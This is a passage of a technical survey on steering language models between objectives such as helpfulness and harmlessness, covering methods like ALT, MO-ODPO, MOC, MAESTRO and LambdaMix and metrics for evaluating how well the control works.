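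A developer can see these failures by plotting achieved scores against requested ones. The line may flatten, turn downwards, or shift when the requested score for the other objective changes. An average over many prompts at one favourable setting would hide these patterns.

### Numbers or words

A model may also have trouble interpreting numeric scores. It has seen "excellent" in millions of contexts before fine-tuning, but "helpful: 2" has no particular meaning until the training data give it one. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2024) compared verbal labels with numeric ones. In its method, ALT, a model writes responses, a judge labels each one in words, and the model trains on the responses with the labels in the prompts. The model then writes new responses with the most favourable label in the prompt, and the cycle repeats.

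For dialogue, they used a 2.8-billion-parameter model called Pythia, with GPT-3.5 as the judge. To compare ALT with SteerLM, they kept the judge and converted its verbal labels into numbers:

| Label in ALT | Label in the SteerLM version |
|---|---|
| Harmless and very helpful | harmful: 0, helpful: 2 |
| Harmless and helpful | harmful: 0, helpful: 1 |
| Harmless and not helpful | harmful: 0, helpful: 0 |
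| Harmful | harmful: 1, helpful: 0 |

With verbal labels, the judge rated 49% more responses as harmless and very helpful, and 50% fewer as harmful. With numeric labels, neither helpful category exceeded its share in the starting model, and the model became less harmful mainly by becoming less helpful, for example by refusing to answer or giving irrelevant replies.

The two versions also differed in perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's uncertainty at each token is, on average, equivalent to choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Abadal Lloret and colleagues use perplexity to judge how far training has moved a model from its starting point. ALT stayed close to the starting model, while the numeric version reached a very large perplexity. High perplexity alone doesn't make a text bad, since the responses people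 preferred in the dataset had a perplexity of about 190. But some of the numeric version's replies were incoherent. When asked about a prank with a sister's shampoo, it wrote three times that the sister was not a person living in the world.

This is weak evidence against SteerLM itself. The original method uses a trained attribute predictor and one large round of fine-tuning on existing responses, whereas this version trained a small model on its own output for 20 rounds, so errors could build up. The scales also run in opposite directions, which may have made them harder to learn, since 0 is good for "harmful" but bad for "helpful".

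Abadal Lloret and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in summarization, testing ALT against Quark, which marks each level of quality with a new token that has no meaning before training. Both methods used the same reward model to sort summaries into five levels, which ALT named with words from "Excellent" to "Horrible". GPT-4 rated ALT's summaries better than those of a PPO-trained model 50% of the time, compared with 36% for Quark's. Familiar words seem to help, but the comparison didn't test numerals.

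Words are less precise, however. A user cannot request a response that is harmful but helpful with the four dialogue labels, and two objectives with five levels each would need 25 descriptions. Abadal Lloret and colleagues tried free-form comments, having GPT-3.5 write a short one on each summary, but after six rounds the trained model's summaries were no better than the starting model's. GPT-3.5 sometimes gave contradictory comments on the same summary, and the researchers suspect this left the trained model with no reliable signal to learn from.

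## Making preference weights the control, in the prompt or in the parameters

Rewards-in-Context lets users state preference weights, but it has to convert them into requested scores, and the conversion relies on a guess about the shape of the Pareto front. Other methods skip this step by giving the weights directly to the model, which learns during training what kind of response suits each weighting.

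### The shared training loop

These methods differ in many details, but they repeat the same five steps:

1. Draw a set of preference weights, say 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for harmlessness.
2. Condition the model on those weights, either with a tag in the prompt or by mixing some of its parameters in the same proportions.
3. Have the model respond to a prompt.
4. Score the response on every objective.
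5. Update the model on the weighted sum of the scores, using the weights from step 1.

Averaged over many weights w, prompts x and responses y, the quantity to maximise is

w₁r₁(x, y) + … + w_K r_K(x, y) − β · log [ π(y | x, w) / π₀(y | x, w) ]

This is the RLHF formula from the first section, except that w now varies across examples and the model's response depends on it.

The table shows how the loop makes a model follow its tag. It lists three possible responses to one borderline question, each with invented scores and its weighted sum under three weightings. Each weighting lists the helpfulness weight first.

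| Response | Helpful | Harmless | 90/10 | 50/50 | 10/90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 2 | −1 | **1.7** | 0.5 | −0.7 |
| Careful answer | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | **1.4** | 1.4 |
| Refusal | −1 | 2 | −0.7 | 0.5 | **1.7** |

The same full answer earns the highest reward under one tag and the lowest under another, so the model must use the tag to earn the highest reward every time. Supervised fine-tuning on tagged responses gives the model a much weaker incentive to use the tag.

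In this loop, the model tries various responses and the weighted sum ranks them, so nobody has to specify scores, and the developer can write a tag without knowing the highest and lowest possible scores.

The scores still need comparable scales, as in any weighted sum, and some methods use each reward's range to normalize them. Lee and colleagues train on the raw scores, so what "50% harmless, 50% helpful" means in their system depends partly on which reward model produces larger numbers.

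### MO-ODPO: the weights decide which response wins

This loop can also use DPO. *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) presents MO-ODPO, which puts the weights in a system instruction before the user's text, for example "Helpfulness: 0.8, Harmlessness: 0.2". This looks exactly like a score tag, and the numbers act as weights only because of how the model is trained.

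For each prompt, the model generates two responses under the same tag. Reward models, which are not given the tag, score both responses on every objective. The response with the higher sum of scores, weighted by the tag, becomes the preferred one in the ordinary DPO loss. If the two responses are the full answer and the refusal from the table, a 90/10 tag trains the model towards the full answer and a 10/90 tag towards the refusal.

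The loss depends only on which of the two weighted sums is larger. If one reward varies much more than the other, it will determine the order in nearly every pair, so Gupta and colleagues rescale each reward to roughly 0 to 1.

They tested the method with two small versions of Google's PaLM 2, balancing helpfulness against harmlessness and summary quality against factual consistency. Across eleven weightings, its Pareto front was better than those of Rewards-in-Context, Rewarded Soups and a version that used the same tag with reinforcement learning. A merge of two specialist models, each trained with online DPO, reached the highest score on each objective separately but offered worse compromises between them.

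An AI judge, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, then compared 1,000 responses. MO-ODPO's win rates were 3–15% higher than the competing methods', with the smallest lead over the reinforcement-learning version. In one published example, these two models responded very differently to the same tag, which put 80% of the weight on helpfulness. Asked how to get a job as a bank teller under a fake identity, MO-ODPO's model advised against it and listed the risks, while the reinforcement-learning version recommended making up skills for a fake résumé.

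The method may depend on the starting model. When Lee and colleagues reimplemented it with adapters on Llama 2 7B, changing the weights hardly changed the scores, even after four epochs (passes through the training data). They had rescaled the rewards and tried several learning rates and values of β. They argue that the weights can change which response wins only if the model already writes pairs in which each response is better on a different objective. They treat the failure as a property of their own set-up, because Gupta and colleagues trained all the parameters of larger models and saw little spread in scores after one epoch but much more later.

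### MOC: weights that are also targets

On some Pareto fronts, a weighted sum of the objectives is highest at an extreme, even when both objectives carry weight. *One Model for All* (He, Yang et al., 2026) illustrates this with a simulated fisherman who spends each time step either fishing or gathering wood. Both activities succeed half the time, so in 200 steps he collects about 100 items however he divides his time. The front is a straight line from 100 fish to 100 pieces of wood. With 60% of the weight on wood, gathering only wood scores 0.6 × 100 = 60, while spending 60% of his time on wood and 40% on fish scores 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 52. A model trained on the weighted sum should therefore end up at one extreme, and in the paper's experiment one objective did tend to take over.

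Their method, multi-objective control (MOC), adds a penalty when the average rewards differ from the weights. With two objectives, it maximises

c₁ · (w₁J₁ + w₂J₂) − c₂ · max(0, D − φ)

J₁ and J₂ are the usual reinforcement-learning objectives for the two rewards, D is the mean squared difference between the average rewards and the weights, and φ is a tolerance, set to 0.1 for the language models. The coefficients c₁ and c₂ add up to one, and the algorithm recalculates them at each step to find an update that improves both terms if possible. It calculates them from the advantages instead of the full gradients, so training takes about as much computation as ordinary RLHF. In the fishing task, MOC's single model divided the catch roughly in proportion to the weights.

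So the same weights mean something different here. In the plain loop, 60/40 states the value of one objective relative to the other, while in MOC it also describes the outcome the model should produce. That brings MOC closer to a score tag, and it has to put the rewards on the same scale as the weights. He and colleagues convert each reward r to

(r − mean) / (2 × standard deviation) + 1

using running estimates of the mean and standard deviation. An average response thus scores 1 on each objective, but weights of 0.8 and 0.2 set targets of 0.8 and 0.2, which are *below* average. Taken literally, the penalty pulls both rewards down, and pulls harder on the less important one. The weighted sum pulls the other way, and the results suggest that it keeps quality up. Still, an operator who wants harmlessness to be as high as possible at a given level of helpfulness might not want any term that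 counts extra harmlessness as an error.

MOC's tag consists of numbered markers, each followed by a weight. He et al. trained Llama 2 7B on eleven fixed weightings, spaced ten percentage points apart. The table compares hypervolume, the area of score combinations that a method's results match or beat, measured from a fixed reference point. The last column shows how well the order of the results matches the order of the weights, where 1 is a perfect match.

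| Method | Humour and helpfulness | Harmlessness and helpfulness | Agreement in order (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOC | 14.18 | 10.22 | 1.00 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.69 | 9.26 | 0.85 |
| Separate specialists | 6.77 | 9.05 | 1.00 |
| Rewarded Soups | 6.10 | 8.91 | 0.98 |

MOC's lead is very large on humour and modest on harmlessness. Part of its lead over the specialists may come from the number of points, since He and colleagues trained specialists at only five weightings, and five points usually cover less area than eleven. The specialists matched MOC's perfect ordering, and Rewarded Soups came close. All the scores come from reward models, with no human evaluation.

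The model also handled weightings it hadn't seen in training. On four random sets of new weights, the order of the results matched the order of the weights perfectly for both pairs of objectives. He and colleagues point out that this is interpolation, because the training weights include both extremes, so every new weighting lies between two trained ones.

MOSLIM, a 2025 method based on reward classification, differs from MOC by inferring the user's preferences from the wording of the prompt. Users don't have to state any weights, but the control is less precise.

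### Which weights to train on

The loop doesn't specify how to draw the weights. The standard choice is a Dirichlet distribution, which generates sets of non-negative numbers that add up to one. It has one parameter per objective, called a concentration. With two objectives and concentrations of (1, 1), every weighting is equally likely. Higher values such as (5, 5) favour balanced weightings, and values below 1 favour the extremes. One of the two objectives gets at least 80% of the weight in about 4% of draws with (5, 5), 40% with (1, 1) and 59% with (0.5, 0.5).

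These differences can determine whether the model learns to use its tag. In the table of three responses, the careful answer has the highest weighted sum whenever both weights are between 20% and 80%. With (5, 5), the careful answer is therefore best in 96% of training examples, so a model that always gives it would gain little by learning to use the tag. With (0.5, 0.5), another answer is better more than half the time.

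The effect is different when there is no good compromise. Suppose the careful answer scored only 0.4 on each objective. The full answer would score highest whenever helpfulness had more than half of the weight, and the refusal would whenever harmlessness did. The model would learn to use the tag even from balanced weightings.

Lee and colleagues found a difference of this kind on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of conversations. For harmlessness and helpfulness, (5, 5) worked better than (1, 1) or (0.5, 0.5), and the model covered a wide range of trade-offs. For humour and helpfulness, (5, 5) was the worst of the three and the front collapsed, but (0.5, 0.5) recovered it.

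A plausible reason is that harmlessness and helpfulness conflict more sharply than humour and helpfulness. When a model with only supervised fine-tuning answered the test prompts, the harmlessness and helpfulness reward models ranked pairs of responses the same way only 26% of the time, compared with 38% for humour and helpfulness. Unrelated rankings would agree 50% of the time. The "humour" reward model mostly rewards short, casual replies, which can still be fairly helpful, whereas a dangerous request leaves fewer options between answering and refusing. Lee and colleagues don't test this explanation directly.

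Gupta and colleagues saw the same two kinds of failure. On helpfulness and harmlessness, low concentrations produced a model that was either helpful or harmless but couldn't balance the two. On summaries, high concentrations produced a model that stayed near one compromise regardless of the tag. Their best settings were 1.0 for the first task and 0.7 for the second. Together, the two studies suggest that developers should tune the concentration for each pair of objectives. This requires repeated training runs, which offset some of the savings from having a single model.

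### An adversary that chooses the weights

Lee and colleagues propose MAESTRO, which adjusts the Dirichlet distribution during training. They argue that training with a fixed distribution optimises average reward, which can come at the expense of rare weightings. Suppose 10% of draws fall in a difficult region. A model that scores 7 on the easy weightings and 3 on the difficult ones averages 6.6, while a model that scores 6 and 4 averages 5.8. The first model has the higher average, but its users in the difficult region are worse off.

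MAESTRO therefore trains the model against an adversary that shifts the distribution towards the weights with the lowest returns. Training starts at (1, 1) and alternates between the two:

1. Draw weights for eight prompts from the current distribution, have the model respond and score the responses.
2. Replace each score with a smoothed rank, roughly the share of the other seven responses that this one beats on that objective. Call the weighted sum of a response's ranks R.
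3. Use these eight results to update the concentrations.
4. Draw new weights for 64 prompts from the updated distribution and train the model on its responses with PPO.

The update in step 3 multiplies each concentration αᵢ by exp(−η · gᵢ), where η is a step size, usually 0.1, and

gᵢ = average over the batch of (R − R̄) · (log wᵢ − expected value of log wᵢ)

R̄ is the batch average of R. If high weights on humour tend to go with low values of R, then g for humour is negative, the concentration for humour rises, and later draws give humour more weight.

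For example, a batch might contain only two responses, one with 90% of the weight on humour and R = 0.3, and the other with 10% on humour and R = 0.7. At concentrations of (1, 1), the expected value of log w is −1, which gives g = −0.22 for humour and +0.22 for helpfulness. The concentrations become 1.022 for humour and 0.978 for helpfulness, and the average weight on humour in the next draws rises from 50% to about 51%. These small steps can add up over a training run.

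In the prompt, a general instruction and a description of each objective follow the weight tag. In one published example, the user asks which animals they can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model lists deer, ducks, bears and others. With equal weights, it gives a similar list and adds that the user should check local laws and get a licence. With all the weight on harmlessness, it declines to answer.

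On harmlessness and helpfulness, MAESTRO covered the same range as (5, 5), the best of the three fixed distributions, with a better trade-off at every point. On humour and helpfulness, it reached regions that none of the three covered. However, the fixed distributions were all symmetric, while the adversary can favour one objective, so an asymmetric fixed distribution might have come closer to MAESTRO's results.

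Rescaling each reward by its known range gave similar fronts to using ranks, so the main benefit of ranks seems to be that the developer doesn't need to know the range.

A more basic problem is that the adversary picks weights where the model's return is low, even if the model can't do better there. In the first section's example with responses A to D, the best possible weighted sum is 7.6 at 80/20 and at 20/80, but only 6.5 at 50/50. The adversary would therefore give even a perfect model extra weightings near 50/50, where its return is lowest but can't improve. Comparing the model's return with the best attainable return at the same weights would avoid this, but measuring that would require specialists, which the method is supposed to replace.

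Changing how weights are sampled can't create a trade-off that the rewards don't contain. In one test with Reddit posts, Lee and colleagues paired a faithfulness reward with a general-purpose reward model for summary quality, and the two rankings of responses were almost independent. MAESTRO's model produced nearly identical summaries at every weighting. Specialist models trained separately also differed only slightly, so the tag didn't cause the lack of a trade-off.

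### Describing the objectives

Lee and colleagues also trained models on the weight tag alone, without the instruction to follow the weights or the descriptions of the objectives. The resulting Pareto fronts reached less far towards the extremes, especially for the pair of humour and helpfulness. Lee and colleagues attribute the larger effect on this pair to a stronger conflict between the two objectives, but their measurements show that the reward models for humour and helpfulness disagree less often than those for harmlessness and helpfulness.

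The wording of the descriptions suggests another reason. The one for humour describes a brief, casual style with quick clarifying questions or playful asides, whereas a reader who saw only "80% humorous" would probably expect jokes. The description specifies what this reward model rewards, while "helpful" and "harmless" are closer to their everyday meanings. Since the ablation removed the general instruction and the descriptions together, it can't show which mattered.

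Descriptions in words may also help a model handle new objectives. A model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness covered most of a front when given only a new prefix, for humour and helpfulness. Lee and colleagues also tested the reverse case. The trained models' scores covered a range four to five times as wide as the starting model's with the same prompts, which suggests that training taught them to act on a stated percentage in general. This is a fairly mild test because the two pairs share one objective.

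### One drift penalty for every weighting

Sharing one model between weightings also changes the effect of the drift penalty. By the formula behind DPO, an ideal specialist for helpfulness multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(r₁/β), up to a constant. If a single model ignored its tag and trained on weightings that averaged 50/50, its ideal result would multiply the starting probability by exp(r₁/2β) · exp(r₂/2β). Each reward would then have half as much influence as it does on a specialist, as if the penalty were twice as strong.

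Lee and colleagues therefore suggest dividing β by the number of objectives. This correction is exact only for a model that ignores its tag completely, and a smaller one is needed as the model learns to use the tag. Dividing β improved the results in their tests, but those runs also allowed the model to drift further before an automatic control tightened the penalty, which may account for some of the gain.

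### Putting the weights into the parameters

A model with a weight tag in its prompt has to learn how "80%" should change its behaviour. Alternatively, the preference weights can act directly on the parameters. Rewarded Soups does this after training, by merging specialists that were trained separately. The methods below mix the parameters during training, so the training loop scores responses from the mixed models.

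Conditional Language Policy (CLP, 2024) keeps separate copies of some parameters for each objective and mixes the copies in proportion to the weights. The objectives can share the remaining parameters, which saves memory. Gupta and colleagues report that adding a weight tag to this kind of mixing can make the control more responsive. Lee and colleagues report that CLP's developers drew weights uniformly, and that models with only a prompt tag were particularly sensitive to how the weights were drawn.

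Panacea, also from 2024, puts the weights inside an adapter. A low-rank adapter adds a small correction to each layer, and one way to write such a correction is as a sum of simple pieces,

s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

where each u and v is a list of numbers and each s sets the strength of one piece. In Panacea, some of these strengths are the preference weights themselves, up to a scaling factor. Raising the weight on helpfulness strengthens the piece tied to helpfulness in every adapted layer. Panacea draws weights uniformly but gives extra probability to the cases where one objective has all the weight.

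LambdaMix is a more recent design by Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*. It gives each objective a whole adapter. If W₀ is one of the frozen base model's weight matrices, the mixed matrix is

W(λ) = W₀ + (α/r) · (λ₁B₁A₁ + λ₂B₂A₂)

Here λ₁ and λ₂ are the preference weights, Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the two small matrices that make up adapter i, r is their shared inner dimension, and α is a fixed scaling constant. The formula adds the *products* of the matrices, which avoids the mismatch from averaging the matrices separately.

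All the Bᵢ start at zero, so every mixture begins as the base model. At each step, the system draws λ, samples a group of responses to a prompt from the mixed model, and standardizes each objective's scores within the group, as in GDPO. It then weights the standardized scores by the same λ and updates both adapters. Training starts with equal weights and gradually widens the range towards the extremes. This is a third way to choose the training weights, besides fixed distributions and MAESTRO's adversary.

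Except at extreme preference weights, both adapters shape every response and the combined reward updates both, so neither is purely a helpfulness or a harmlessness adapter. This trains them to work together, whereas merged specialists combine changes that were learned separately.

Karouzos and Aletras tested which parts of the loop matter by training four versions of Qwen3.5-9B on PKU-SafeRLHF, with the same architecture, data and training budget. The full method varies the adapter mixture and the reward weights together during training. The other three fix one or both at 50/50. At test time, all four versions ran at the same eleven mixtures. The *span* is the difference between the highest and lowest mean score across those mixtures.

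| What varied in training | Hypervolume | Helpfulness span | Harmlessness span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture and reward weights together | 0.874 | 1.931 | 1.982 |
| Mixture only | 0.814 | 0.116 | 0.108 |
| Reward weights only | 0.796 | 0.138 | 0.175 |
| Neither | 0.820 | 0.117 | 0.169 |

Varying only one component gives almost no control. The helpfulness spans are 0.116 and 0.138, about the same as the 0.117 for the version trained for a single balance throughout.

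Varying only the mixture fails because every mixture is rewarded for the same 50/50 balance, so all the mixtures learn to behave alike. Varying only the reward weights fails because a single mixture generates all the responses and the model has no information about which weights apply to the current example, so at best it learns an average. The same reasoning should apply to tags in a prompt, since a tag that doesn't match the reward weights gives the model no useful information.

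The pattern held on two other tasks. For maths problems with formatting instructions, the span in accuracy was 0.287 when the mixture and the reward weights both varied, 0.050 when only the mixture varied and 0.017 when only the reward weights varied. For rewriting comments to hide personal details, the amount of original wording that survived had spans of 0.050, 0.001 and 0.0005 in the same three cases. Karouzos and Aletras leave open whether the mixture and the reward weights have to be exactly equal. A developer might get a wider range by using an 80/20 mixture whenever the reward weights are 70/30.

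Even a wide span describes averages, and individual prompts can deviate from them. One test prompt asks for popular manipulation techniques in marketing. As the weight on helpfulness increases from 0 to 0.5 to 1, the reward model's helpfulness score for the response rises from 4.7 to 5.7 to 8.0. The harmlessness score falls from 10.6 to 5.8, then rises to 7.8 because the last response happens to include more about ethical marketing than one might expect at that setting.

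Gupta and colleagues object that mixing parameters for each request takes a lot of computation when users want different weights, and more as the number of objectives grows. For two small adapters, the overhead may be acceptable. LambdaMix's adapters for Qwen3.5-9B have 13.2 million parameters in total, about 0.15% of the model, compared with 6.6 million for a prompt-conditioned version with a single adapter. A server can also compute each adapter's contribution separately and scale it by the user's weight, without building a new set of parameters. An operator who wants one fixed balance can merge the mixed adapters into the base model's parameters, and generation then takes no more computation than before.

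### Output heads on the language model

Multi-Action-Head DPO, the method in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, puts the control in the last layer, with one output head per objective. Given the body's internal vector h, head k computes

z_k = V_k h

which is a list with one number for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's number, the more likely the head is to choose it. If h has 4,096 entries and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, an output head needs about 131 million multipliers, while a linear reward head, which produces only one number, needs 4,096.

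Suppose an operator combines the heads' outputs as w₁z₁ + w₂z₂. After conversion to probabilities, this combination gives each token a probability proportional to

π₁^w₁ · π₂^w₂

the same product that multi-objective decoding uses. But multi-objective decoding runs a full specialist for each objective, while here the body runs once per token and only the last layer runs several times. If the heads are linear, mixing their outputs is also the same as mixing their parameters, since w₁V₁h + w₂V₂h = (w₁V₁ + w₂V₂)h.

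The saving limits how much the heads can differ. Like reward heads, they all take the same vector h as input, so their next-token predictions can differ only in how they use the information in h. In LambdaMix, by contrast, the preference weights can change the computation in every adapted layer. Because each head is trained for its own objective, training doesn't score responses from the mixtures. Results at intermediate balances therefore depend on how well the heads combine, much as they depend on how well the specialists combine in Rewarded Soups.

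During training, MOC and MAESTRO also give the language model one *value head* per objective, which predicts the reward that the model's response will get. PPO compares the actual reward with this prediction to decide whether the response did better or worse than expected. Value heads share a body with the model that writes the text, as output heads do, but they only predict scores, like reward heads. The developer can delete them after training without changing the model's responses.

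## Measuring how well the control works

A developer with an adjustable model needs to know how good its trade-offs between objectives are, and whether changing the setting moves the model between them. A model can do well on one and badly on the other. Its responses might balance the objectives well but stay the same when the control tag changes, or they might change as the tag specifies but be poor at every setting.

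### Why hypervolume is not enough

The usual measure of trade-off quality is *hypervolume*, as in the earlier comparison of MOC with other methods. For two objectives, it is the total area covered by rectangles drawn from the reference point to the mean scores at each setting, with overlaps counted once. For three, it is a volume. *UniARM* (2026), a paper on steering a model with a reward model during decoding, notes that hypervolume rises when results get closer to the Pareto front or cover more of it.

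Hypervolume combines quality and coverage in one number, so a gain in one can hide a lack of the other. Suppose a test uses three settings, with weights of 0, 0.5 and 1 on the first objective. A responsive model scores (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 1) on the two objectives. The rectangles from (0, 0) to these points cover a combined area of 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, counting overlaps once. A stuck model scores (2.5, 2.5) at every setting, so its control does nothing, but its hypervolume is larger, at 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25.

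Hypervolume correctly reflects that the stuck model offers a better even balance than (2, 2), and an operator who wants only that balance should choose the stuck model. But hypervolume doesn't measure control. The ablation by Karouzos and Aletras had a similar result. The version trained for a single fixed balance had a hypervolume of 0.820, compared with 0.776 for a model trained to follow weights in its prompt, yet the second model's scores moved more than twice as far when the weights changed.

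*APEX* (2026), a paper on vision-language generation, points out that the result also depends on the reference point. Measured from (−1, −1), the responsive model covers 13 and the stuck one 12.25, so their order reverses. Lee and colleagues set the reference point slightly below the lowest score any compared method gets on each objective. Adding one very poor method could therefore change which of the others comes first.

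Karouzos and Aletras instead use a fixed reference point, equivalent to a raw score of −9 on both helpfulness and harmlessness, which is far below the scores of their better models. So LambdaMix's equal-weight setting alone has a hypervolume of 0.787, about 90% of the 0.874 for all eleven settings together. Hypervolumes from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same scores, scaling and reference point.

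### Measures of control

Other measures look at how the results change with the setting:

- The number of *non-dominated settings* counts the distinct results that no other setting of the same model dominates.
- *Span*, as before, is an objective's highest mean score minus its lowest.
- *Reversals* are steps at which an objective's weight goes up and its mean score goes down.
- The *mean weighted score* multiplies the scores at each setting by the weights requested there, adds them, and averages the sums over all settings. Some papers call it the inner product.
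- The score for the *worst-served preference* is the lowest of those weighted sums.
- The *preference gap* is the highest weighted sum minus the lowest.

The table shows them for the two models above and for a *backwards* model, which produces the responsive model's three results in reverse order.

| Measure | Responsive | Backwards | Stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume from (0, 0) | 6 | 6 | 6.25 |
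| Non-dominated settings | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Span, each objective | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Reversals, each objective | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Mean weighted score | 2.67 | 1.33 | 2.5 |
| Worst-served preference | 2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Preference gap | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both span and reversals are needed to distinguish the three models. The backwards model has the same span as the responsive one, and the stuck model has no reversals because its scores never move. In Karouzos and Aletras's rewriting task on Qwen3.5-9B, the prompt-conditioned model had no reversals on hiding personal details, but its span was 0.009, a difference of one comment out of the 111 tested.

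Reversals can also come from noise. If the setting has no effect, the means only fluctuate, and about half the steps will go down. Eleven settings give ten steps, so around five reversals per objective suggest that the control has no effect. On helpfulness and harmlessness, the three least responsive conditioned models in the same comparison had between four and seven reversals.

A wide span isn't necessarily good. On maths problems with formatting instructions, a system that routes between adapters had an accuracy span of 0.767 on Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 0.483 for LambdaMix. The extra range came from settings with very low accuracy, which few operators would choose.

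The measures based on weighted sums describe how well the model serves each stated preference, which is useful to know but differs from how well it obeys the control setting. Lee and colleagues warn that the preference gap can be small because a model ignores the setting, and they interpret it alongside the worst-served preference and the front itself. In the example, the stuck model scores better on both the gap and the worst-served preference, so only the front shows that it is stuck.

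He and colleagues report Kendall's tau for MOC, which measures how well the order of the results matches the order of the settings. They order the results by their angle from a fixed reference point. Tau is the number of pairs of settings in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs, so a complete reversal scores −1. Tau ignores how far the scores move, so a model whose scores move by a thousandth in the right direction can get a perfect 1.

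A perfect score is also weak evidence when there are few settings. Five results in random order have a one in 60 chance of being perfectly ordered, forwards or backwards. For eleven results, the chance is about one in 20 million. He and colleagues tested their specialists at five weightings and their own method at eleven, so the perfect score they report for their method is stronger evidence than the one for the specialists.

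### Requested levels, miscalibration and side effects

The most direct measure for a score tag is the absolute difference between the requested score and the score obtained, calculated for each reply and then averaged. Averaging the scores first can hide errors. If the target helpfulness score is 2, and half the replies score 0 and half score 4, the mean score is 2 even though every reply is off by 2.

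Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, divide this error into two parts. *Miscalibration* is too much or too little of the requested change. *Side effects* are changes in qualities that nobody asked to change. Their task is rewriting a text, so there are three points to compare: the original's scores z₀, the requested scores z* and the rewrite's scores ẑ. With d = z* − z₀ for the requested change and m = ẑ − z₀ for the actual one, the measures are

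steering error = |z* − ẑ|

miscalibration = |(d − m) · d| / |d|²

side effects = |part of m at right angles to d| / |m|

Suppose the original scores 0.4 for reading difficulty and 0.5 for formality, and a user wants a difficulty of 0.7 with no change in formality. The rewrite scores 0.6 and 0.65. Difficulty rose by 0.2 instead of the requested 0.3, so miscalibration is 0.1/0.3, or 0.33. Formality also rose by 0.15, out of a total movement of 0.25, so the side-effect score is 0.15/0.25, or 0.6. The steering error is √(0.1² + 0.15²), or 0.18.

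Chang and colleagues used fixed rules to measure four qualities: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Fixed rules are cruder than a reward model, but anyone can check them, and they avoid errors from a learned judge. The main test had 64 source texts from news, social media, novels and synopses, with 32 goals for each. Every goal changed three of the four qualities, using prompts such as "make this slightly more formal". They sampled goals evenly because real chat logs contain many requests for longer, more formal text but few for shorter, more formal text. Score tags also need testing on evenly sampled goals, since their training data contain few examples of unusual combinations.

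The best Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for picking scores at random. Its median side-effect score was 0.718, which means a rewrite moves about as far in unrequested directions as in the requested one. Larger models were better calibrated, but their side effects hardly improved. Miscalibration fell from 0.667 in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to 0.455 in the 70-billion version.

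Some side effects follow correlations between qualities. When asked to make a text harder to read, the 70-billion-parameter model also made it more formal. Its error was 0.404 when a prompt asked it to move both qualities in the same direction and 0.535 when the prompt asked for opposite directions. These models had no training on control tags, and newer ones may do better, so the numbers are mainly useful for deciding what a test should include.

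Chang and colleagues then trained the 8-billion-parameter model on reading difficulty and formality alone, using reinforcement learning with the steering error as a penalty. The table gives averages over 1,024 held-out requests, each to change either difficulty or formality.

| Version | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
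| Best of 128 attempts, before training | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained on the full steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained on miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained on side effects only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

Training helped a great deal, almost entirely by improving calibration. The side-effect score before training was low partly because the model copied the source text unchanged in 13% of cases, which avoids side effects but makes none of the requested change. Training on side effects alone brought that score close to zero but made miscalibration much worse, so a test should always report both.

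A developer applying these measures to a system that answers questions needs a substitute for the source text, and the model's reply to the same prompt without a tag would be a sensible one. Weight tags don't usually request a level, so they have no steering error or miscalibration in this sense, but they can still have side effects worth measuring. For example, raising the weight on harmlessness might also make replies half as long or lower accuracy on arithmetic.

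### A test procedure

A basic test with two objectives needs seven steps:

1. Sweep the first objective's weight from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, which gives eleven settings. If training used only certain weights, add a few that it didn't use.
2. Give the model the same held-out prompts at every setting, with the same decoding method and length limit.
3. Repeat the whole process, including training, with several random seeds.
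4. Score every reply on both objectives, and on qualities that should stay constant, such as length, factual accuracy and the rate of refusals on harmless questions.
5. Plot each objective's mean score against its own weight. A plot of the Pareto front alone doesn't show which setting produced which point unless somebody labels them.
6. Report an interval with every mean and every comparison.
7. Run the same sweep, with exactly the same prompt text, on the model as it was before it learned the tags.

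Karouzos and Aletras followed the first two steps on 1,354 prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, with one greedy reply per prompt and setting, or 14,894 replies for each model they swept. They give no intervals. Lee and colleagues ran five seeds and report standard deviations. On summaries, MAESTRO has the highest hypervolume, 1.478 against 1.470 for Bone Soups, but its standard deviation over the seeds is 0.111, so the lead is far too small to be meaningful. On harmlessness and helpfulness, the lead is 10.59 to 9.48, with standard deviations of 0.22 and 0.11, and is probably real.

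Intervals are especially important for the span, because a maximum minus a minimum is never negative. If eleven means fluctuate independently with a standard error of 0.05, a stuck model, which doesn't respond to the control, will have a span of about 0.16 on average. The difference between the two end settings is safer to test because it averages zero for a stuck model, and its sign shows whether the control works in reverse. Since both ends use the same prompts, the developer can subtract the two scores for each prompt and calculate an interval for the average difference. This interval accounts for variation between prompts but not between training runs, so the test also needs several seeds.

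The last step shows how much of the control comes from the training. Instruction-tuned models already respond to phrases like "80% harmless", and descriptions of the objectives in the prompt can also change the replies before any training on tags. In the transfer test described earlier, Lee and colleagues used a model without this training as a baseline, and its range was much narrower than the trained model's. If the two ranges are about equal, the developer can skip the training and use the prompt alone.

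With three objectives, Lee and colleagues tested 13 settings instead of the full 66, spread over the corners, edges and interior of the possible weightings. Thirteen settings are enough to detect a control that has no effect, but they could miss a small region where the control goes wrong.

### What automatic scores can hide

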